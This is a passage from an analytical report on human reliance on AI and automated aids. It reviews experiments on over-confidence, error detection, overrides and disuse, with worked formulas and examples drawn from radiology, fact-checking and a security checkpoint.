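Papenmeier and colleagues expected this because they thought people would notice fewer mistakes on harder sentences. They also point to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When the classifier labels a hooded jacket as a laptop, for example, the mistake is easy to remember.

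Two other classifiers made no mistakes. One labelled only easy sentences, and the other labelled the mixture. Participants thought the second was significantly less accurate, so some of them must have doubted correct labels.

A simple formula separates the two ways in which people can misjudge an aid. Let m be its true accuracy, n the share of its errors that people notice, and f the share of its correct outputs that they mistake for errors. If people weigh every supposed error equally, then

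perceived accuracy = 1 − n(1 − m) − fm.

For a perfect classifier, m is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − f, so any shortfall comes from correct outputs that people wrongly doubted. Now suppose a classifier is right 73% of the time and people wrongly doubt 10% of its correct outputs. If they notice half its errors, they will put its accuracy at about 79%. If they notice 90% of its errors, they will put it at about 68%. The shares of outputs doubted and errors noticed are invented, but they illustrate how people could judge two equally accurate classifiers quite differently.

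Doubts about correct output also matter for the hypothesis, because operators who get no feedback can mistake their wrong overrides for caught errors. However, Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to judge the classifier, not to report how many of its mistakes they had noticed. Their results are therefore consistent with step 2, but the study did not measure detection rates or test whether people's opinions of themselves changed.

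Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) reached a similar result in work on how people learn about AI. According to the summary in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people gave lower estimates of an AI's accuracy when it erred on an easy task than when it erred on a hard one. This is again a belief about the AI, and it could leave people too pessimistic about the AI on hard tasks without making them too optimistic about themselves.

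*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how noticeable an automated decision support system's errors were and how much experience people had with the system. Varying how noticeable errors are is closer to this report's definition of an easy error than comparing easy and hard tasks is. But the experiment examined how well people estimated the system's reliability, and the officer could estimate that accurately without knowing how many of the system's errors she catches.

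### Errors on easy tasks and willingness to pay

Anthis and colleagues expected people to avoid an AI tool more after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. In their experiment, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and more complex ones had more boxes or a fork. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Before each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction. At the end, they saw a summary of how often it had failed.

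They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. For each new diagram, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, wrote an instruction for the tool, and received 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. This method rewards people for bidding what the chance is worth to them. A participant who expects to succeed 60% of the time, and cares only about average winnings, should bid 30 cents. Someone who bids 40 cents instead could pay 35 cents for a chance worth 30, and someone who bids 20 could miss that chance when the price is 25.

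People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell much less steeply than the tool's success rate.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Tool's success rate | Average bid | Success rate at which the bid breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| Three | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| Five | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the bids and does not measure what participants believed. Participants had to write the instruction themselves, and some may have doubted that they could write a good one. Others may have disliked gambling or thought the likely reward wasn't worth the effort. A bid therefore combines trust in the tool with confidence in one's own ability to use it, and testing the hypothesis requires separating the two.

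Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard tasks. The average bid was 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, and the estimated difference in the statistical model was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent. An effect of five cents, which Anthis and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect, is therefore unlikely. An effect of two or three cents is still possible, and would be as large as the effect of seeing two more errors.

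They also tested whether errors on easy tasks were at least as damaging as two additional errors on hard tasks, allowing a margin of five cents. One of the two comparisons met this standard. The direct comparison is better evidence, because two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so an experiment could meet the standard even if task difficulty made no difference.

Some of their other results do suggest that difficulty matters. Participants answered general questions before and after the experiment about how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy tasks lowered those expectations more than errors on hard tasks did (p = 0.036). That test was one-sided, meaning it looked for an effect in only one direction, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five failures on easy tasks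 led to lower bids than five failures on hard tasks. This difference in bids came from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

#### A prediction that easy errors reduce confidence

Anthis and colleagues expected lower bids because they thought failures on simple diagrams would surprise people and make the tool seem unpredictable. Participants would then be less confident in their ability to predict its performance, and would bid less to avoid the risk. This reasoning conflicts with the over-confidence hypothesis, under which catching an easy error raises people's confidence in their own calibration.

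The null result does not show which of these views is correct, because an average bid reveals little about how confident people are that they know when to use a tool. Suppose one participant has concluded that the tool fails on simple diagrams but handles complex ones well, so she bids 5 cents for each simple diagram and 45 cents for each complex one. Another has no idea when the tool will fail and bids 25 cents every time. With equal numbers of simple and complex diagrams, both bid 25 cents on average, although only the first believes she can tell when to use the tool. The gap between a person's bids for different tasks would be more informative than the average, provided the researchers also asked how certain the person was.

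Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between how well a tool's pattern of success matches people's expectations and how clearly people perceive that pattern. They suggest that an unexpected pattern need not discourage people who can learn it. The experiment made the pattern fairly easy to learn because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse. Someone who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and then succeed on the rest could reasonably conclude that they had worked out when it fails.

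Such a conclusion can also be wrong. Anthis and colleagues define clarity as how certain people are of their estimates of what the tool can do, so a person can have high clarity and still be mistaken. They also cite Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), who found that people who see an AI perform one task often don't get better at predicting how it will do on another. If their confidence rises anyway, they become over-confident, but that study concerns the quality of the predictions and doesn't establish whether confidence changes.

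The participants' predictions in the first part of the experiment show how often each person correctly anticipated success or failure. If the researchers had also asked people how many of their next ten predictions would be right, they could have compared that estimate with the actual number. They would then have measured something very close to people's confidence in their own calibration.

The contrast with Papenmeier and colleagues may arise because people reading ambiguous sentences could overlook a wrong label, whereas people watching the diagram tool received a summary of all its failures. If easy errors lower opinions of an aid mainly because people notice more of them, telling people about every error should remove most of the difference between the effects of easy and hard errors. The two experiments also differ in their tasks and in what participants had to do, so this explanation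 is a guess. A direct test would run the sentence-labelling task twice, once with every mistake marked and once with none marked.

### Errors people are shown and errors they catch

Telling people about errors also removes the experience of catching them, on which the hypothesis depends. If a supervisor tells the officer that the program missed a pistol yesterday, she learns something about the program, but finding the pistol herself would also give her what looks like evidence of her own skill. Participants who watched the diagram tool predicted its performance but did not inspect its output for mistakes or decide whether to accept it.

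In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested a situation closer to the officer's. Their 75 participants first studied a series of pictures. On each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before and rated their certainty. An aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time then recommended one of the pictures. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid.

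In this experiment, participants catch an error when they choose the correct picture, the aid recommends the other one, and they keep their original choice. Yang and colleagues found that an error by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong. It also lowered trust slightly more when the participant's first choice had been right, though this effect was marginally significant. So when someone catches an error, the correct first choice makes the aid look worse by comparison, but the correct final answer limits the loss of trust.

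Participants in the experiment learned whether each final choice was right, and because there were only two pictures, they could work out whether the aid had been right too. The officer at the checkpoint gets no such feedback when she and the program both miss a knife. In the experiment, errors that led to a wrong final answer reduced trust in the aid more than other errors did, but at the checkpoint they would usually not reduce it at all. If people react to known errors in the same way in both places, the officer's trust will depend too much on the errors she caught and too little on those that did harm.

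That could keep her trust in the program too high, while Madhavan and colleagues found that easy errors lowered trust. The two results are compatible. A conspicuous failure may lower her trust on the day it happens, and her trust may then recover because she doesn't hear about hidden failures. Which effect is stronger would depend on how often each kind of error occurs. Neither result shows what the officer comes to believe about her ability to tell the two kinds of error apart.

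The certainty ratings do not show this either, because participants gave them before they saw the aid's recommendation. The ratings therefore measure confidence in recognising a picture unaided. It would have been closer to step 5 to ask participants, after their final choice, how certain they were that they had been right to follow or override the aid. Researchers would also need participants to estimate their own performance across many trials, because someone can be certain about a few easy overrides and still know that they miss many errors.

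An experiment with pairs of participants could separate the effect of catching errors from the effect of seeing them. One member of each pair would look for the aid's mistakes. The other would see the same cases with the mistakes the first had caught already marked. Neither would be told about the errors the first had missed. Both would then estimate how many of the aid's next 20 errors they would catch, and work through a new set of cases containing 20 errors, most of them hard to catch.

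If catching errors causes over-confidence, the people who searched for errors should overestimate their performance more than their partners do. If easy errors mainly make an aid seem unpredictable, as Anthis and colleagues expected, both members of a pair should give lower estimates than people who saw only hard errors. If easy errors affect only trust, both members should use the aid less but stay as confident in their own ability to catch its mistakes. The researchers would have to compare people of similar skill, since those who catch more errors may have good reason to be more confident.

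## Experiments on self-confidence and the use of automated advice

According to step 6 of the hypothesis, an over-confident operator will accept and override the aid less accurately on hard cases. In the experiments that bear on this step, researchers measure or infer how confident people already are and compare that with how they use advice, rather than making them over-confident by letting them catch errors. The evidence mostly suggests that over-confident people take too little advice (disuse). But the experiments nearly always concern confidence in the task or in the final answer, and some of the apparent effect comes from how researchers calculated it.

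### People who overestimate their own scores

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions, each about a short passage. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After the first batch, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right. The researchers sorted people by the difference between their estimated and actual scores, and found that 101 had overestimated.

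| First batch of six questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Correct advice taken after starting out wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Right answers kept when the advice was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The people who overestimated themselves would have scored 67% by copying the AI. They scored well below that, mainly through disuse of the AI, taking only about a quarter of the correct advice that would have helped them. Yet their trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

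The last row seems to show that they also gave in to wrong advice more often, but it is hard to interpret. The AI was wrong only twice per batch, and people who did badly may often have started out wrong on both of those questions, so they had no right answer to keep. A group that switched in only 32% of its disagreements is also unlikely to have abandoned 73% of its right answers. The average may have counted people with no right answer to keep as zero, which could explain the figure.

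A larger problem is how people were grouped. They had to estimate their score after advice, which depended on how much advice they took. Two people might each start with two right answers and expect to finish with four. The one who accepts the AI's correct advice on two more questions scores four and counts as accurate, while the one who rejects it scores two and counts as having overestimated. Both had the same opinion of themselves, so in such a case the disuse produces the over-confidence rather than the reverse.

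Chance also affects which group people fall into. Suppose everyone has a two-thirds chance of getting each question right, knows this, and so always estimates a score of four out of six. Then 32% of them will score below four and appear over-confident, with an average score of 44%. Another 35% will score above four and appear under-confident, with an average of 88%. The groups can therefore differ widely in accuracy even when everyone is equally skilled and judges their own skill equally well.

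#### The tutorial

About half the participants worked through a four-question tutorial between the first and second batches. After each question they saw the right answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, an explanation of their mistake. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the four questions.

He and colleagues then looked at the 87 people who had misjudged their scores in the first batch and taken the tutorial. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions in the first batch and 1.14 in the second. Those who had overestimated themselves took more of the correct advice that could help them (36%, up from 24%), and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. None of the improvements in how this group used advice passed the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Among those who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell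 from 73% to 55%.

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given the underestimators too high an opinion of themselves, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes. But luck would produce much the same results with no tutorial at all, because people who were unusually lucky or unlucky in the first batch will on average have more ordinary luck in the second. In the invented group that always estimates four, the average error among those who misjudged the first batch falls by a third, from 1.31 questions to 0.88 in the second batch, although nobody has learned anything. The real participants' errors also fell by about a third.

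The same objection applies to the finding that people whose overestimation shrank most also gained most in accuracy. Overestimation is the estimate minus the score, so if the score rises and the estimate doesn't change, overestimation falls by definition. The correlation between the two changes would be −1 in the invented group, and it was −0.77 among the real overestimators.

A better test would compare people who took the tutorial with people who misjudged themselves just as badly but did not take it. He et al. compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, and found no significant difference in second-batch accuracy or reliance. However, if the tutorial helped some people and harmed others, as they believe, the two effects could have cancelled out.

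### Giving one's own evidence too much weight

A person who ignores good advice may overrate their own evidence or underrate the adviser's. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They then gave their own probability, and payment rewarded accurate answers. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. In the second, about 2,000 people judged 40 each under several arrangements, one of which gave them no AI estimate.

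In the first stage, people were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%. When the AI gave a probability near 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true.

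To find out why people gave the AI too little weight, Agarwal and colleagues first assessed how strong people's own evidence was. They took the ratings that people gave without AI help and checked how often statements with a given rating were true. They then estimated how people combined evidence of that strength with the AI's probability, allowing for the lower effort people made when they saw that probability. Finally, they compared the result with the most accurate way to combine the two.

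People gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as they should have, but gave their own evidence far too much. Weighting their own evidence correctly would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1 points, and correcting everything would have added 2.2.

A simpler model shows how this works. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In the model,

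log odds of the answer = b × (log odds from the AI) + c × (log odds from one's own evidence).

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources err independently, the weights on the AI's assessment (b) and on the person's own evidence (c) should both be 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.8 and c at 1.6. Suppose a person's own evidence makes a statement 70% likely to be true and the AI puts it at 20%. Combining these correctly gives 37%, so the person should answer "false". With the estimated weights, the person arrives at 56% and answers "true".

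People can also refuse to follow the AI because they neglect it rather than because they are over-confident. In an earlier experiment with radiologists, the estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own evidence. With those weights, the person in the example arrives at 59% and also answers "true".

The fact-checking experiment is better evidence than a comparison of groups sorted by their scores, because it does not define over-confidence by the outcome that over-confidence is meant to explain. But the researchers did not ask participants how good they thought their evidence was. They inferred over-confidence from a model that assumes everyone combines evidence by the same rule, and they had not preregistered this analysis.

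Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, so selective feedback cannot have caused their over-confidence. An operator might therefore overweight her own evidence even in a workplace where every miss is discovered. In Moore and Healy's terms, the participants were too sure that their beliefs were accurate, whereas step 5 concerns people who overestimate their performance. The checkpoint officer could be too sure that a particular shape is an umbrella handle and still have a realistic idea of how many of the program's errors she catches.

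#### Better aids and harder tasks

If people give their own evidence too much weight, a better aid should leave them further below what they could achieve. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reported this pattern. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) repeated the test with 127 people and also varied the task's difficulty. Participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid, and the researchers compared their performance with that of an ideal user. Participants always fell short of the ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

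Signal detection theory shows why difficulty matters. If a person and an aid err independently and each gives graded evidence, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

d′ (together) = √[d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²].

If an aid and a person each have a d′ of 2 on an easy task, their best joint d′ is 2.83, so a person who ignores the aid loses 0.83. On a hard task, where the person's d′ is only 1, the best joint d′ with the same aid is 2.24, and a person who ignores it loses 1.24. If the aid's d′ is 3, the loss on the hard task is 2.16. People who ignore aids to the same degree on every task therefore lose most when the task is hard and the aid is good.

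That fits the explanation in *Leaving money on the table* that people don't rely on the aid more when it improves or the task gets harder. Over-confidence, habit or ignorance of how good the aid is could each cause this. Comparing people with an ideal user shows how much worse they perform by underusing the aid, but not why they underuse it.

Agarwal and colleagues also predict that people using a newer AI would be less accurate than the AI alone. Their participants saw estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and were about as accurate as it was. On a sample of 5,000 statements, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right 86.4% of the time. If people reacted to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right only 83.0% of the time. This prediction assumes that people react the same way to a given probability whichever model it comes from, which may not hold once users learn how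 good the new model is.

### Better scores and inflated estimates

People can also overestimate how well they perform with an AI even when they don't underuse it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window, and participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message before answering. They rated their certainty after every answer and estimated their total score at the end.

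Participants scored about 13 out of 20 on average, roughly three points better than an earlier sample who had solved the same problems without AI. But they overestimated their scores by about four points. This gap was large even though overestimation usually shrinks as scores rise (the hard–easy effect). People who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

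A second experiment, with 452 people, produced the same pattern. This time Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for accurate self-assessment and recruited their own comparison group without AI. So the lack of an incentive to think carefully about their scores was probably not the only reason participants overestimated them in the first experiment.

He and colleagues found a different pattern in who overestimated themselves. In their experiment, 46 of the 63 lowest scorers did so, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less skilled people overestimate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a computational model to their own data and found that the effect disappeared when people used AI. Luck may account for part of the difference, since a score based on six questions is a poor guide to skill, and anyone who happens to score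 low is likely to have overestimated their score.

It is also unclear what the participants were over-confident about. Someone who copied every answer from ChatGPT because they believed it to be nearly infallible would overestimate their score, but their mistake would be about the AI. Someone else might think ChatGPT mediocre and believe they had corrected most of its errors. Both would estimate their score at 17, but the first would probably go on to rely on the AI too much (misuse) and the second too little (disuse). The experiment is therefore good evidence that people misjudge what they achieve with an AI, but it doesn't show what they would do with its next answer.

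### Weighing confidence against trust

One simple account of reliance is that people compare their trust in an automated aid with their confidence in themselves, and use the aid when their trust in it is higher. If this is right, a person who becomes over-confident should use the aid less even if their trust in it stays the same.

Some evidence supports the account. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite De Vries and colleagues, who found that the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people gave control to the automation or kept it. They also cite Kantowitz and colleagues, who found that people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust were more likely to ignore automated advice, particularly in familiar surroundings.

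Researchers in Berlin and Tel Aviv tested the account with 80 students, who acted as quality inspectors and decided which products were faulty by looking at bars of different lengths. They first worked alone for 60 trials and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Next they practised with an alarm system, rated their trust in it on the same scale, and used it for 200 trials. The system was less sensitive than the students for half of them and more sensitive for the other half. Within each half, only some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

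The students' confidence after working alone averaged 3.48. Their trust after practice averaged 3.35 for the strong system and 2.53 for the weak one. On the simple account, students should have ignored the weak system, and more confident students should have relied less on either system.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 1.05 | 2.60 |
| The students alone (average of all groups) | 1.79 | 1.79 |
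| Together, without feedback | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Together, with feedback | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Ideal user (calculated) | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The students followed the weak system enough to do worse than they had done alone. They relied too little on the strong system and stayed well below what it could have achieved by itself, although feedback helped. Students who trusted the system more relied on it more when it raised no alarm (r = 0.31), but the researchers found no correlation between self-confidence and any measure of reliance or performance.

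They concluded that over-confidence was probably not the main reason for disuse. They thought people treat the aid as a teammate, giving its opinion some weight even when it is poor and insisting on contributing even when they would do better to leave the decision to the aid. This would explain why the same people might follow a bad aid too much and a good one too little.

The last row of the table qualifies this conclusion slightly, because an ideal user would make some use of the weak system, which the researchers believed the students should have disregarded. If the system's errors are unrelated to the student's, the student can use its signal to decide uncertain cases, which would raise d′ from 1.79 to about 2.0. So some reliance on the weak system was sensible, but the students gave it too much weight or followed it on the wrong trials.

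The lack of a correlation with confidence is also limited evidence. With 80 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.22 would not reach statistical significance, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. All the students had practised with feedback before they rated their confidence, which may have corrected the most over-confident among them. The rating also measured confidence rather than over-confidence, since the confidence of a student who gave a 5 may have been justified.

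The conflict with the earlier findings may be smaller than it seems. De Vries and colleagues studied whether people hand over control, whereas the students saw the system's signal on every trial and had to decide what to do with it. Patton's distinction between these two situations suggests that self-confidence matters less when the signal is always shown. The officer's program draws its boxes whether she wants them or not, so her situation is closer to the students'.

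#### Accurate trust and finding errors

*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people who judge an automated aid's reliability accurately also use it well. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, some people's trust and reliability estimates followed changes in the aid's actual reliability more closely than others', but there was no evidence that this helped them perform the task or identify the aid's failures.

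This could happen because a person can know how often an aid errs without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. Likewise, knowing her own detection rate might not help the officer catch more hard errors, unless it led her to look longer or ask for a second opinion. This is a problem for step 6, which assumes that she would make more accurate decisions if she saw herself more accurately.

### When the aid errs more often on hard cases

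People need more help on hard problems, which is a reason to rely on an aid more, but most aids also make more mistakes on those problems, which is a reason to rely on them less. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, examined which reason has more influence. In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from another vessel with the help of an aid that recommended a direction. A problem was hard if the ships were going to pass so close together that it was difficult to see which turn was safer.

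| Difficulty | Recommendations that were wrong | Recommendations that students followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 41% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to depend on the aid more as problems became harder, but students depended on it less. The researchers think this was probably because students noticed the aid's errors and trusted it less. Even among correct recommendations, students followed fewer on hard problems than on medium ones, so their caution on hard problems also led them to reject good advice.

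The students seem to have recognised some of the aid's individual errors, as well as trusting it less on hard problems. They followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. If they had gone by difficulty alone, they would have followed about 73% and 68%, because the wrong recommendations all came on medium and hard problems. In the first experiment, where difficulty varied unpredictably and the aid was right 87.5% of the time, students barely distinguished between correct and wrong recommendations, following 72% and 68% of them respectively.

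This matters for the officer, whose improved program makes most of its remaining errors on hard images. The students adapted to a similar aid, but they saw a score after every manoeuvre, so they could learn that advice on hard problems was often bad. Without such a score, the officer might respond to a hard image only by wanting more help, and accept the result when the program fails to flag a knife turned edge-on. Or she might rely on her record of catching the program's errors. The experiment does not show which she would do, because Pharmer and colleagues asked students about their trust in the aid but not about their confidence in themselves.

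Trust only moderately predicted what the students did. In the first experiment, with 72 students, trust and the share of advice followed had a correlation of 0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation between individuals' trust in automation and their dependence on it. Changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

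Zhang and colleagues kept an aid's accuracy the same on easy and hard problems. In their first experiment, 36 students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They did this alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. In general, valid advice did not help students reach correct answers faster, but its benefits were clearer on the difficult shapes.

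The two studies suggest that people seem to use advice on hard problems when it stays accurate and reject more of it when errors accumulate there, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the rejection. The comparison is loose, since Zhang and colleagues measured speed and Pharmer and colleagues measured choices. Zhang and colleagues also left out four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid misled them on difficult shapes, because this suggested that they were not engaged in the task. These students may instead have been the people who relied on the aid most, in which case leaving them out hides some of the misuse.

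In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Performance then depended less on how reliable each aid was and more on whether the individual piece of advice was right. People can adapt to an aid's weaknesses only if they can work out what those weaknesses are.

### Confidence in the task and confidence in judging the aid

These studies report several kinds of belief, and each answers a different question about the officer.

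| Study | What people rated, or researchers inferred | What it would be for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Number of right answers after advice | How many bags she and the program judge correctly |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Strength of one's own evidence, inferred from answers | How much she trusts what she sees in one image |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Number of right answers with AI help, and certainty about each answer | How many bags she and the program judge correctly, and how sure she is about each |
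| Experiment with student inspectors | Confidence in decisions made alone, and later with the system | How well she screens with the program off, and then on |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Trust in the aid | How good she thinks the program is |

None of these studies reports directly measuring how well people think they can tell when to follow the aid, which is the belief in step 5. So even the clearest evidence that over-confidence leads to disuse is about people who overrate their own evidence or their final results.

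It may still be possible to estimate that belief from questions that Fernandes and colleagues asked. Participants estimated their score with AI, their score without it, and the AI's score on its own. Suppose someone expects to solve 11 of the 20 problems alone, thinks the AI would solve 15, and expects to solve 17 with its help. Copying the AI's answers would get them 15. If their errors and the AI's are independent, always choosing correctly between the two answers would get them 17.75 on average. To expect 17, they must therefore believe that they can pick the right answer most of the time when they and the AI disagree.

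Researchers could compare that implied belief with how often the person chose correctly when they and the aid disagreed. The comparison would work best with an aid that gives a single fixed answer. People using a chatbot may expect a higher joint score because they trust their prompting to get better answers, rather than because they trust themselves to spot its mistakes.

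## Evidence from professionals and everyday users

It is hard to tell from workplace records whether operators overrate themselves, because the records don't identify errors that nobody noticed. Software at a security checkpoint could log every box the program draws and every bag the officer clears. The log would show her overrides and the errors she caught. But if she and the program both missed a knife, the entry would look the same as one for a harmless suitcase, with no box drawn and the bag cleared. The two entries could be told apart only if someone later found the knife.

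Sometimes a decision affects whether anyone can later discover that it was wrong, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe it for chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended. If the radiologist and the AI both dismiss a shadow, the patient may never have the test that would expose the mistake.

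### What an override rate can mean

The simplest figure to take from a log is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the operator rejects. It combines caught errors with wrongly rejected advice:

override rate = eD + (1 − e)F,

where e is the aid's error rate, D is the operator's detection rate and F is the share of correct outputs that the operator overrides. The table applies this to the officer, who starts with a detection rate of 65% and wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations.

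| What happens | Program's error rate | Detection rate | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 65% | 2% | 8% |
| The developer removes most easy errors | 5% | 35% | 2% | 4% |
| The officer stops looking closely | 10% | 19% | 2% | 4% |
| The program gets worse | 16% | 65% | 2% | 12% |
| The officer catches every error | 10% | 100% | 2% | 12% |
| The officer rejects more good advice | 10% | 65% | 6% | 12% |

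A manager who sees an officer's override rate halve can't tell whether the program has improved or the officer has become careless. A rise to 12% could also come from either perfect vigilance or disuse. Because over-confidence can lead to misuse or disuse, neither a rise nor a fall in the rate is evidence of over-confidence.

The override rate is more useful if the employer knows how often the program is wrong. If the program is wrong 10% of the time and the officer overrides only 4% of its recommendations, she can't be catching more than 40% of its errors. If she overrides more than 10%, some of her overrides must be mistakes. But the error rate from the developer's tests may not hold for the bags at a particular checkpoint, and someone would have to audit the outputs she accepted to narrow these limits.

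### Radiologists and AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom also ran the fact-checking experiment with Wikipedia statements, had five chest specialists assess 324 old cases. They treated the specialists' average opinion as the correct answer so that they would not have to depend on later outcomes. Another 227 radiologists then read cases from this set under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays but had no access to patients' histories. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

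By itself, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's on average, but not significantly more accurate. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answer.

The gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would have been confident that the finding was absent.

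Regression to the mean may explain some of the difference between unsure and confident radiologists. A radiologist who gives a very low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without AI. Since most of those patients presumably didn't have the condition, the second estimate would look worse. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference between confident and uncertain AI predictions, because the AI's figure is the same every time.

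#### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues analysed the radiologists' estimates with the same kind of model used for the fact-checkers' answers, in which the weights on a person's own judgement and on the AI's evidence should both be 1. In the August 2026 version of the paper, radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26.

The AI's predictions did harm because radiologists treated them as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, but that can't by itself explain the harm, because people who underweight good evidence still adjust their judgment in the right direction, just by too little.

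For example, suppose one patient in five has a condition and the AI gives one patient a probability of 40%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition because it is twice the usual rate. But that figure may be based on a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and judged harmless, leading her to put the probability at 10%. In that case the AI's figure adds nothing and she should stay at 10%. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 16%. Similarly, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

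The underweighting agrees with the laboratory experiments in which people made too little use of good aids, but it is less clearly a sign of over-confidence. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence far too much weight (1.6), while the radiologists gave theirs slightly too little. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists' weight applies to the probability they stated without AI, which could itself have been too extreme. But Agarwal and colleagues report that their results held when they corrected for such errors. The radiologists seem mainly to have misunderstood what the AI's prediction added to their own reading.

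About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Martin (2026) in which radiologists who better judged their own accuracy gained more. This gives some support to step 6 of the hypothesis because it links self-knowledge to better use of an aid. But it is only a correlation, and knowing how well one reads X-rays is different from knowing when the AI is right.

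The experiment did not test how radiologists formed their beliefs, or whether catching the AI's errors had changed them. Its practical conclusion is that, given these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

### Teachers and deliberately wrong marks

The radiologists had to interpret ambiguous images. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave professionals a much easier task. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of its five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which should have received an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw one with only one right answer, which should have received a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The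 researchers also randomly varied whether the teachers believed that a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

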